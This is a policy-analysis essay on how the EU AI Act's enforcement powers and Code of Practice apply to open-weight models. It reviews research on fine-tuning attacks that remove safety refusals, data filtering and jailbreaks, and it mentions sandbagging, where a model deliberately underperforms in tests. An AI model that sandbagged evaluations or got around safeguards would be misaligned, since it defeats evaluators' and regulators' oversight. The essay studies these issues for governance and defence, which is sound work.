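For systemic-risk models, the objection is that Article 55 suits companies that control access to their models, and it has a good deal of merit. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which discusses the risk that releasing a biological model could make bioweapons easier to develop, describes restricting who can use the model as a typical mitigation. A hosted provider can restrict access and still sell its product, but an open-weight provider would have to give up open release, at least for a while. Article 55 could therefore push developers towards closed models even though it does not require them to close their models.

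Even lighter duties may have some effect. The owner of the open image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew official support for both, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act (quoted in Mojica-Hanke et al.). The owner also wanted to tidy up its range, and it may have dropped such old models anyway, so it's unclear how much the Act contributed.

*Recital 102*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives two reasons for exempting open-source models. Such models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and their providers already ensure a high level of transparency by publishing the weights, architecture and usage information. The second reason largely explains why the exemption covers documentation, since there is less need for a separate file describing a model that anyone can inspect and run. It doesn't justify an exemption from safety duties, because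 being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous. Under Recital 104, openness is therefore not a sufficient reason to excuse a systemic-risk model from compliance.

The argument that open models support research and growth also applies above the systemic-risk threshold, however. A more capable open model is probably more useful to researchers and small companies, and the recitals don't explain how to weigh this against the added risk. An open-source developer could fairly complain that legislators considered this benefit when they waived some paperwork for models below the threshold, but not when they set the rules for the riskier models above it.

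This still isn't a convincing case for exempting open-source providers from Article 55. They can't monitor or correct the model after release, which both makes the duties hard to meet and adds to the risk. An exemption would also let a developer with a dangerous model avoid the safety duties by publishing its weights under the MIT licence.

The case for adapting the duties to open release is stronger. The Code's drafters partly did this. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, the Code takes account of the difficulty of monitoring misuse after release and emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and communicating risks. Adapting the duties would help most with incident reporting and cybersecurity, where some measures available to a provider that hosts its model are impossible or pointless for published weights. It would help less with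 mitigation, because if a model's dangerous capabilities are serious enough and the provider has no safeguard that survives retraining, no version of the duty could both address the risk and let the provider publish the weights.

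## What can the AI Office demand of a provider?

The table lists the powers that Articles 89 to 93 and 101 give the Commission to enforce the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, available on EUR-Lex, did not change the articles granting these powers.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Form | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | At any time | None in particular | Nothing specific |
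| Information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Request with reasons and a deadline | Supply correct and complete information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic-risk model | Decision requesting access | Give access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", with a further condition for risk mitigation | Request | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
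| Fines (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Decision, after hearing the provider | Pay |

### How a case starts

The AI Office can look into a model without a complaint or a suspicion. Article 89 allows it to take the actions it needs to monitor compliance, including whether providers keep to codes of practice (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). The Office can test a hosted model by using the service as customers do. If the model is open-weight, the Office can download it and run whatever tests it likes, probably without the provider knowing.

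Companies that build AI systems on a model can also complain about its provider. They must describe the facts, name the rules they think the provider broke and explain why. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must also identify themselves and show that they qualify as downstream providers.

Writing for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) warned in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that such companies often depend on the provider and may fear retaliation, such as worse access or higher prices. A company that runs its own copy of published weights has much less to fear, because the provider can't cut off its access.

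Many of the people likely to find a dangerous capability in an open-weight model are researchers, who have no formal right to complain unless they also build a system on the model. They can still write to the Office, which can investigate on its own initiative, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162* page. A provider's employees can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

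Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send the Office a qualified alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, and at least a simple majority must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert.

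The panel's alerts can include information it gathered itself, so its members could download an open-weight model, test it and raise an alert without the provider's help. They could hardly do this before release, however. Even if the developer offered hosted access first, more than 30 experts would have to agree to the alert before the developer released the weights.

### Information that isn't in the weights

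Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider's lawyers may answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

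A provider must answer every request for information under Article 91, which states that the provider "shall supply" the information. For the AI systems that the Office supervises, the 2026 amendment also allows voluntary requests. A company may decline a simple request, but any information it does give must be correct. It must answer if the Office makes the request by decision.

The power to request information may be the most useful one over a model whose weights are already public, because much of what the Office still doesn't know is in the provider's records. The Office could ask Moonshot AI whether and when it knew that Kimi K3's training compute would pass the threshold. The answer would largely settle whether Moonshot had to notify the Commission, and when.

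The Office could also ask how a provider filtered dangerous material out of the training data, or whether the model still refused harmful requests after the provider tried to train it not to. Outsiders can repeat that test on the published weights, at some expense, but they can't find out what the provider knew before it published them. That knowledge could determine whether the provider was negligent, which matters for a fine.

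An open-source provider whose model doesn't pose systemic risk may have no documentation to hand over, since Article 53(2) exempts it from having to write any. The Commission can still ask it for other information, for instance to check whether it qualifies for the exemption.

### Testing the model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 isn't enough. The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert, without first asking for documents. In both cases, it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the Member States.

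These conditions limit the Office's powers over capable models below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Office can evaluate such a model to check whether its provider complies with the ordinary duties, but the Commission would probably have to designate the model before investigating systemic risks under Article 92.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission is much more specific. Under Article 2 of that regulation, access may cover:

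- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model;
- everything that the provider's own employees can access.

The Commission's decision must specify the kind of access, its conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. This presumably rules out a query limit so low that testing would take months.

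Uuk considers access to the weights particularly important because tests through an API can miss some risks. For example, a model might deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, an independent evaluator, warned that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model were not robust to sandbagging. An evaluator with the weights can study the model's internal computations and retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear.

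The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, Uuk argues, a provider could watch what the evaluators do and adapt the model's behaviour.

Several of these provisions matter much less once the weights are public. The Office can then download the weights, inspect and modify the model as it runs, and retrain it on its own hardware. The provider can't log this work, so the Office doesn't need to ask it to disable logging. Access to the provider's infrastructure remains useful for studying the provider's hosted version, with its filters and monitoring. It might also help if the Office lacked the hardware to run a very large model at scale.

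Employee-level access is still valuable after a model's weights are published, because a developer's staff may be able to use versions the company never released, such as copies saved during training, the model before its safety training, or a more capable successor. The specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4-Pro may be another example. Employees may also be able to see internal test results and the training data, which no one can read off the published weights.

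Uuk wanted the regulation to explicitly mention model versions without safety measures. The final text doesn't, but if employees can use such a version, the Commission can include it in its request. It is less certain that the Commission can request training data, because Article 2 doesn't name it and the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. A provider might therefore insist that the Commission use Article 91 instead.

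The Office has a reason to open a formal evaluation even when it can download the model itself. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only on the basis of an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92". Tests that the Office runs informally as part of its monitoring, without consulting the Board, probably don't qualify. Tests by outside researchers don't qualify either, however thorough they are. Such tests could persuade the Office to open an evaluation. If the weights are already public, the Office could finish that evaluation sooner because it wouldn't have to wait for the provider to hand them over.

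### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation lets it choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, has had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months, or has previously been appointed as an evaluator. The expert must declare any interests and keep the provider's information confidential and secure. A provider that doubts an expert's suitability can send the Commission reasoned observations, and the Commission can end the appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

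Uuk asked for declarations of interest and for a way to remove compromised experts, and the final text includes both. It doesn't go as far as Uuk wanted on past ties to industry. The Commission only has to take the listed factors into account, and they don't expressly cover research funding, free computing access or seats on advisory boards. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But Uuk accepted that there are few qualified AI evaluators and proposed a transitional period in which they could come straight from AI companies.

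Doubts about an expert's independence are easier to resolve for an open-weight model, because the provider, a university or a rival company can repeat the expert's tests on the same weights. With a closed model, outsiders often have to trust the people who had access.

### What Article 93 leaves open

The power to request measures matters most for the release of weights, and it is also the hardest to interpret. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to:

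- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk in the EU;
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, but doesn't have to. A provider can be fined for refusing the request, even though it is called a "request", and the same is true of requests for information.

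Point (a) covers documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but it omits Article 55, which contains all the safety duties specific to systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore can't clearly use point (a) to tell a provider that has done no adversarial testing to start. After its own evaluation, the Commission could use point (b), but that point covers mitigation, and it's debatable whether running the missing tests counts as mitigation.

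The legislators may have left out Article 55 on purpose. Whether mitigation is sufficient is a matter of judgement, so they may have wanted the Commission to examine a model before giving its provider instructions. But this doesn't explain why they left out the article's duty to report serious incidents, since the Commission wouldn't need to evaluate a model to establish that its provider had failed to report one.

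The omission of Article 55 from point (a) could also be an oversight. Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that "compliance with the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, without excluding any of them. A court might rely on this wording to read Article 55 into point (a), but it might equally refuse to extend a provision that can lead to fines.

In either case, a provider can't safely ignore Article 55, because the Commission can fine it directly for a breach. The gap affects only the Commission's ability to tell the provider what to do next.

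Point (c) is more important for open weights, and its only stated condition is in the opening words, "necessary and appropriate". It can be read in at least three ways.

If point (c) is an independent power, the Commission could request a restriction, withdrawal or recall whenever it could show that this was necessary and appropriate, without having evaluated the model or found a breach. The model might not even have to pose systemic risk. The wording supports this reading, because the legislators attached a condition to point (b) but not to point (c). Read this way, point (c) would give the Commission its widest authority over open weights. A convincing test result from outside researchers might be enough for it to ask a provider to take down its download page within days.

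The power to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model can be read as a way to enforce the provider's duties. Recital 164 supports this reading, because it lists these measures among the ways to enforce compliance with the obligations. The Commission would then have to identify a duty that the provider had breached, but it wouldn't need its own evaluation if other evidence proved the breach. For example, if a developer published the weights of a systemic-risk model without any adversarial testing, the Commission could show the breach from the developer's own documents.

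The Commission would have a much harder case against a developer that tested its model carefully, judged the risk acceptable and published the weights. It would have to argue that publishing them breached the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The dispute would then be about how much risk Article 55 allows, which the Act does not quantify.

**Point (c) could be read as a last resort**, although nothing in Article 93 makes it depend on point (b). On this reading, the Commission would need at least the evaluation and the serious concern that point (b) requires, and might have to try milder measures first. Lawfare describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate, with restriction or recall reserved for the most extreme cases. It would also be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to remove a model from the market than to request an extra safeguard.

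This last reading would also work poorly for open-weight models, because people could keep downloading a model while the Office evaluated it. To act quickly, the Commission would have to rely on interim measures, which have a separate legal basis.

The second reading seems the most convincing. It fits the recital and doesn't add a requirement for an evaluation that the legislators left out. In practice it may differ little from the third, because the Commission must still show that a measure is necessary and appropriate. The Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model over a missing copyright summary, or over a risk that nobody had tested, so it would usually want an evaluation before a withdrawal based on risk. With open weights, however, it could argue that waiting for one would make the withdrawal ineffective.

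Article 93 also doesn't specify how long a restriction lasts or what a provider must show to have it lifted. This omission is common. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and finds that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI. None gives a complete account of when operation could resume. A provider that agreed to hold back its weights would want to know which test results would allow it to publish them. The Commission could and probably should include such conditions in its request.

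### Binding commitments

During the structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

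Commitments could suit a planned open-weight release well. The provider might commit to offering only hosted access for three months, or to publishing the weights only after testing whether the safeguards survive retraining. The Commission would get a delay or a safer model without having to defend its reading of point (c). A commitment made after publication would achieve much less, because it can cover future versions and the provider's own services but not the copies other people hold.

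It's less clear what happens if the provider breaks its commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for not complying with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a commitment is something the provider offers. The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings, and it could then fine the provider for any underlying breach. By contrast, for the AI systems that the Commission supervises, the 2026 amendment makes breaking a binding commitment a ground for a fine in itself. A provider that promised to hold back its model's weights and then published them might therefore dispute whether it could be fined for the broken promise alone, and other people could copy the weights during the dispute.

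### How large the fines can be

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties under the Act, withholds information or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to comply with a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

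The same maximum fine applies to all of these. Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that don't comply with information requests or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match the Act's general penalty for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists separately from the fines for model providers.

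For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is therefore €300 million, not €100 million. If the lower ceiling applied, a provider with alarming test results might find it cheaper to refuse access than to let the Commission prove a breach.

Giving the weights away doesn't lower the maximum fine, because it is based on the provider's total turnover, not what it earns from the model. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The general penalties cap fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. In theory, a research group with a turnover of €2 million could be fined more than seven times that. This is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate, but the possibility may still worry a small lab more than it would worry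 Google.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which typically grow with each day that a company fails to comply. Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft Implementing Regulation gave any grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final regulation mentions them only in its rules on time limits, so the Commission would have trouble imposing them on a model provider. This weakness matters for open weights because people could make more copies each day that a provider left its download page up after the Commission had requested a withdrawal. The Commission would have to hear the provider before imposing even a one-off fine.

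The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order the company to retain data, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own group's model, as well as systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If Moonshot offered a chatbot based on Kimi K3 in the EU, the Office could use these powers to investigate the chatbot. It could not use them to search Moonshot's offices for evidence about the decision to publish K3's weights. It would have to rely instead on what Moonshot handed over, what whistleblowers reported and what it could learn from the weights.

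## How does the Code of Practice decide whether weights may be published?

Under the Code of Practice, the provider decides whether to publish a model's weights. A provider that has signed the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must follow a set procedure before deciding and justify the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The chapter sets the same steps for publishing a model as for only hosting it, with no separate test for open weights. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and goes through the steps again. Several of these steps are much harder to pass when anyone can download and retrain the model.

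### Identifying the risks

The provider must always assess four risks: that people use the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, that they use it for large-scale cyberattacks, that they use it to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers, and that humans lose control of it. The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

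Appendix 1 lists possible sources of these risks, including "release and distribution strategies", "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse the model. A provider planning an open release therefore can't assess its model as if it would stay on the provider's own servers.

Suppose someone with little scientific training wants help with a biological weapon. If the provider hosts the model, they must get past the provider's filters without losing their account. If the weights are public, they can use a copy that no longer refuses and ask it as many questions as they like, unobserved. The model has the same capabilities in both cases, but harm is more likely with public weights, so a risk estimate for the hosted version would be too low for an open release.

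### Testing what an attacker could build

Appendix 3 requires the provider's tests to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. Most people who misuse a hosted model can only write prompts. People who misuse an open-weight model can also fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choice), so the provider must fine-tune it in testing too. The Model Report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability. For an open release, the assessment without safeguards is probably more realistic.

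The chapter doesn't specify how much skill or money the provider should expect misusers to have. The glossary is more precise about outsiders who try to steal weights, describing them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such a group wouldn't need to steal published weights and could spend the money on fine-tuning them, so it seems reasonable to test an open release against misusers with at least these resources.

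OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, though under its own safety policy. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. To simulate this attacker, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it kept its general abilities. They also trained one version on biology tasks, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

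The team compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss did no better than o3, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints.

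According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

This is good evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, but it has limits. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try teaching the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what those models could do. And knowing that a model is no better than o3 doesn't tell us how far below High it is. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

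The Code normally also requires a signatory to have independent outside evaluators test the model, with adequate time and access, a check that OpenAI's comparison didn't include. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A signatory that can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search can go ahead without them, but must account for the added uncertainty.

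### Where the provider draws the line

Under Measure 4.1, which covers the acceptance determination, the provider must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's "High" threshold could serve as such a tier if the company attached test scores to it. The provider must set out its tiers in a Safety and Security Framework, a document that covers all its models, and explain why using the tiers keeps the risks acceptable.

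The provider must also leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. An open release arguably needs a wider margin for all of these, because other people may keep giving the model better tools and training for years, and the provider won't be able to fix errors in their copies. The chapter sets no numerical margin and only requires it to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

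Under Measure 4.2, the provider may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the provider must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The need to foresee risks matters a good deal for open weights, because a provider that publishes them has to rely on its forecast.

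The measure mentions licence terms as a way to restrict a model. Such terms may influence companies that take legal advice, but they won't stop someone who is planning a crime. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

The provider therefore chooses the tiers, most of the tests and the margin, and applies them to its own model, so two careful providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. The Framework must describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders affects the decision, but the chapter doesn't require the provider to seek that input. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Commission can still disagree with the provider's reasoning, since the duty to mitigate systemic risks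 comes from the Act.

A provider can update its Framework at any time if it records what it changed and why, and sends the new version to the Office. It could therefore raise a tier's threshold a month before publishing a model that would otherwise have reached it, although it would leave a written record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining the criteria beforehand at least keeps providers from loosening them just before a release, but this is only partly true.

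### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A provider can justify publishing a model's weights by arguing that the model isn't capable of enough harm to rule out publication, even without safeguards. OpenAI relied mainly on this argument for gpt-oss. It is probably becoming harder to make for the leading open-weight models. Closed models were reaching OpenAI's High threshold in biology in mid-2025, at least by the company's own cautious judgement, and in 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models' abilities in biology might lag behind their general ability, but a provider could hardly assume so without testing.

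If the model reaches a dangerous tier, the provider has to rely on safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into complying) as examples. They must also suit the way the provider releases the model. The measure lists input and output filters as possible safeguards, but these do little once the weights are published because users can run the model without them.

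Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not a much more durable safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on making such safeguards resistant to fine-tuning. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Other researchers have broken the same kinds of defence in at most several hundred steps, where a step is one small update of the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this laborious enough.

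*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering, by running the same attacks on each. Every model became highly compliant with harmful requests under at least one attack while keeping most of its abilities. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The paper also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so well-meaning users may remove a safeguard by accident.

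A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of them, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. In the last phase of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the stricter one would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

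The team then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example from a scientific paper. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this. No combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the information.

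It's debatable whether this would be robust enough for Measure 5.1. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would probably cost little more than $100 to rent. The attacker that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could spend about ten thousand times as much. But such an attacker would also need good training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000, and data on actual weapons should be harder to assemble. They also measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and similar tests, which show little about whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

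Newer results suggest that filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the compute. If the trend continues, filtering would be a strong safeguard for today's leading open-weight models, but these are far larger than any model in the experiment.

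OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Halving the data may not have been enough, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can work, depending on how developers carry it out.

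Models trained on biological sequences instead of text need their own tests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that measure how much compute it takes to restore abilities that filtering removed from protein models of different sizes. It cites an earlier study that fine-tuned Evo 2, a biological model, on viral genomes its developers had excluded from its training data, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

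Filtering also suits some of the four specified risks better than others. It seems most useful for biological and chemical weapons, where a model needs precise knowledge from a limited set of documents. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same skills, so removing them would make the model less useful to both. Manipulation and loss of control probably depend more on general abilities and tendencies, and filtering has worked poorly on tendencies such as toxicity. If a model reached the cyber tier its provider had set, the provider would therefore struggle to name any safeguard that would still work after the weights were published.

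### Holding the weights back at first

Measure 5.1 also lists staged access as a safeguard. A provider can limit a model to vetted users, expand access gradually, or withhold the weights at first. Staged access is the only listed safeguard that clearly works against fine-tuning attacks by outsiders, but only until the provider publishes the weights.

How much a delay achieves depends on what people do with the time. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for ten days before releasing the weights, only about a third of the four weeks (20 business days) described in the chapter as appropriate for most evaluations, although a provider can start testing before it offers a model to anyone. If vetted security teams got a model some months early, they could use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers had their own copies, though this would help less against biological weapons.

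Watching hosted users also reveals only part of what will happen after publication, because they work behind the provider's filters and can't alter the weights. Letting customers fine-tune the model on the provider's servers would partly remedy this. Casper and colleagues describe it as an intermediate step that would let the developer see more realistic misuse. They also discuss running part of a model on the user's device and the rest on a server, though attackers might be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Providers could also release weights in encrypted form, but so far that works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

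Moving from hosted access to published weights should require a new assessment. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. If those reasons relied on filters and account checks, publishing the weights would clearly undermine them. If a "deliberate change to a model" triggered the update, the provider must finish it before release. Even if a provider argues that publishing the same weights doesn't change the model, Measure 4.2 separately requires it to determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds, and an assessment of the hosted version would hardly be enough for that.

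The provider must keep monitoring the model once it is on the market. For an open-weight model, this mostly means following public forums, code repositories, known malware and reports from users and researchers. But under the glossary's definition, post-market monitoring ends when the provider retires the model from the market. If a provider took down its download page, its duty to monitor could formally end while thousands of people still ran their copies. That seems the wrong result for a model withdrawn because it was dangerous, though the provider would still have to track serious incidents.

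### How published weights change other providers' duties

An open-weight release can also reduce what the Code requires of other companies. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. This duty ends once they publish a model's weights. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it when they could download a better one for free.

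Each time someone publishes a more capable model, the exemption covers more closed models. If Kimi K3 is more capable than a European company's closed model, the company could drop the chapter's security measures for its own model, whether or not Moonshot had signed the Code or assessed K3 properly. The text doesn't specify whether the exemption applies when the closed model is worse overall but better at one dangerous task. It probably shouldn't, because the chapter is meant to reduce systemic risk and a stolen copy would still give the thief a capability that wasn't freely available.

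Under Appendix 2, a provider can also have lighter duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and been covered by a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

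The provider then has to show that its own model:

- creates no materially different risk scenario;
- scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk;
- has no known differences, for example in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If the provider succeeds, it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and some of its duties to give researchers access and publish summaries no longer apply. It still has to determine that the risks are acceptable.

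A provider can use another developer's open-weight model as a reference model, but having the weights isn't automatically enough. The chapter presumes that the provider knows enough about the model only if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, which usually includes training details that companies don't publish. An older model such as Llama 3.1 405B meets the date condition, but using it as the reference model would help only with new models that are no more capable than it is.

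A hosted model would rarely be a suitable reference for an open-weight one, even if the weights were identical, because publishing the weights adds scenarios in which people fine-tune the model or run it without filters. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to host a model, declare it safe and use that declaration to skip outside evaluation before publishing the weights.

A reference model can also lose its status, in which case the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. This delay may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the provider can limit access in the meantime. The provider can't do that once the weights are published, so the missing tests could come too late.

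### Does a similar open model make the risk acceptable?

If a company has already published a model that could help with biological weapons, a provider might argue that publishing another one adds little risk. The chapter does not expressly make a risk acceptable for this reason, but it leaves some room for the argument. A provider must estimate the probability of harm, and it can use market analyses of other models in its assessment. If attackers can already get an equally useful model, a new one may not change that probability much.

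The chapter defines its risk tiers by what a model can do, so a model's tier doesn't depend on how many others have reached it. Commitment 6 contains an exemption based on public weights, but the commitments on risk acceptance and safety mitigations do not. This probably means that existing models can lower the risk estimate, but the provider must still determine for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

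OpenAI gave this argument considerable weight when it released gpt-oss, partly because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. But Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on the argument alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear step up. If each model were 5% better at a dangerous task than the last, ten releases would add up to an improvement of more than 60%. Every provider could still truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than what people could already download. A new model may also be more useful to attackers than an older one with the same scores if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

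The similarly-safe rule could allow the same kind of drift, because it disregards minor increases in capability and lets an assessed model become the reference for the next. The rule requires a safety margin when comparisons are uncertain, which should slow the drift. It would be safer to compare each new model with the original reference as well as the latest one.

### Too weak or unworkable?

Several critics want someone other than the provider to set the acceptable level of risk. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who contributed feedback to the Code, praises the chapter but argues that regulators should eventually set explicit thresholds. He cites US aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but concedes that such figures are currently hard to define for AI. CSET worries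 that commercial interests could influence providers' decisions and that the chapter requires providers to publish too little for outsiders to check those decisions.

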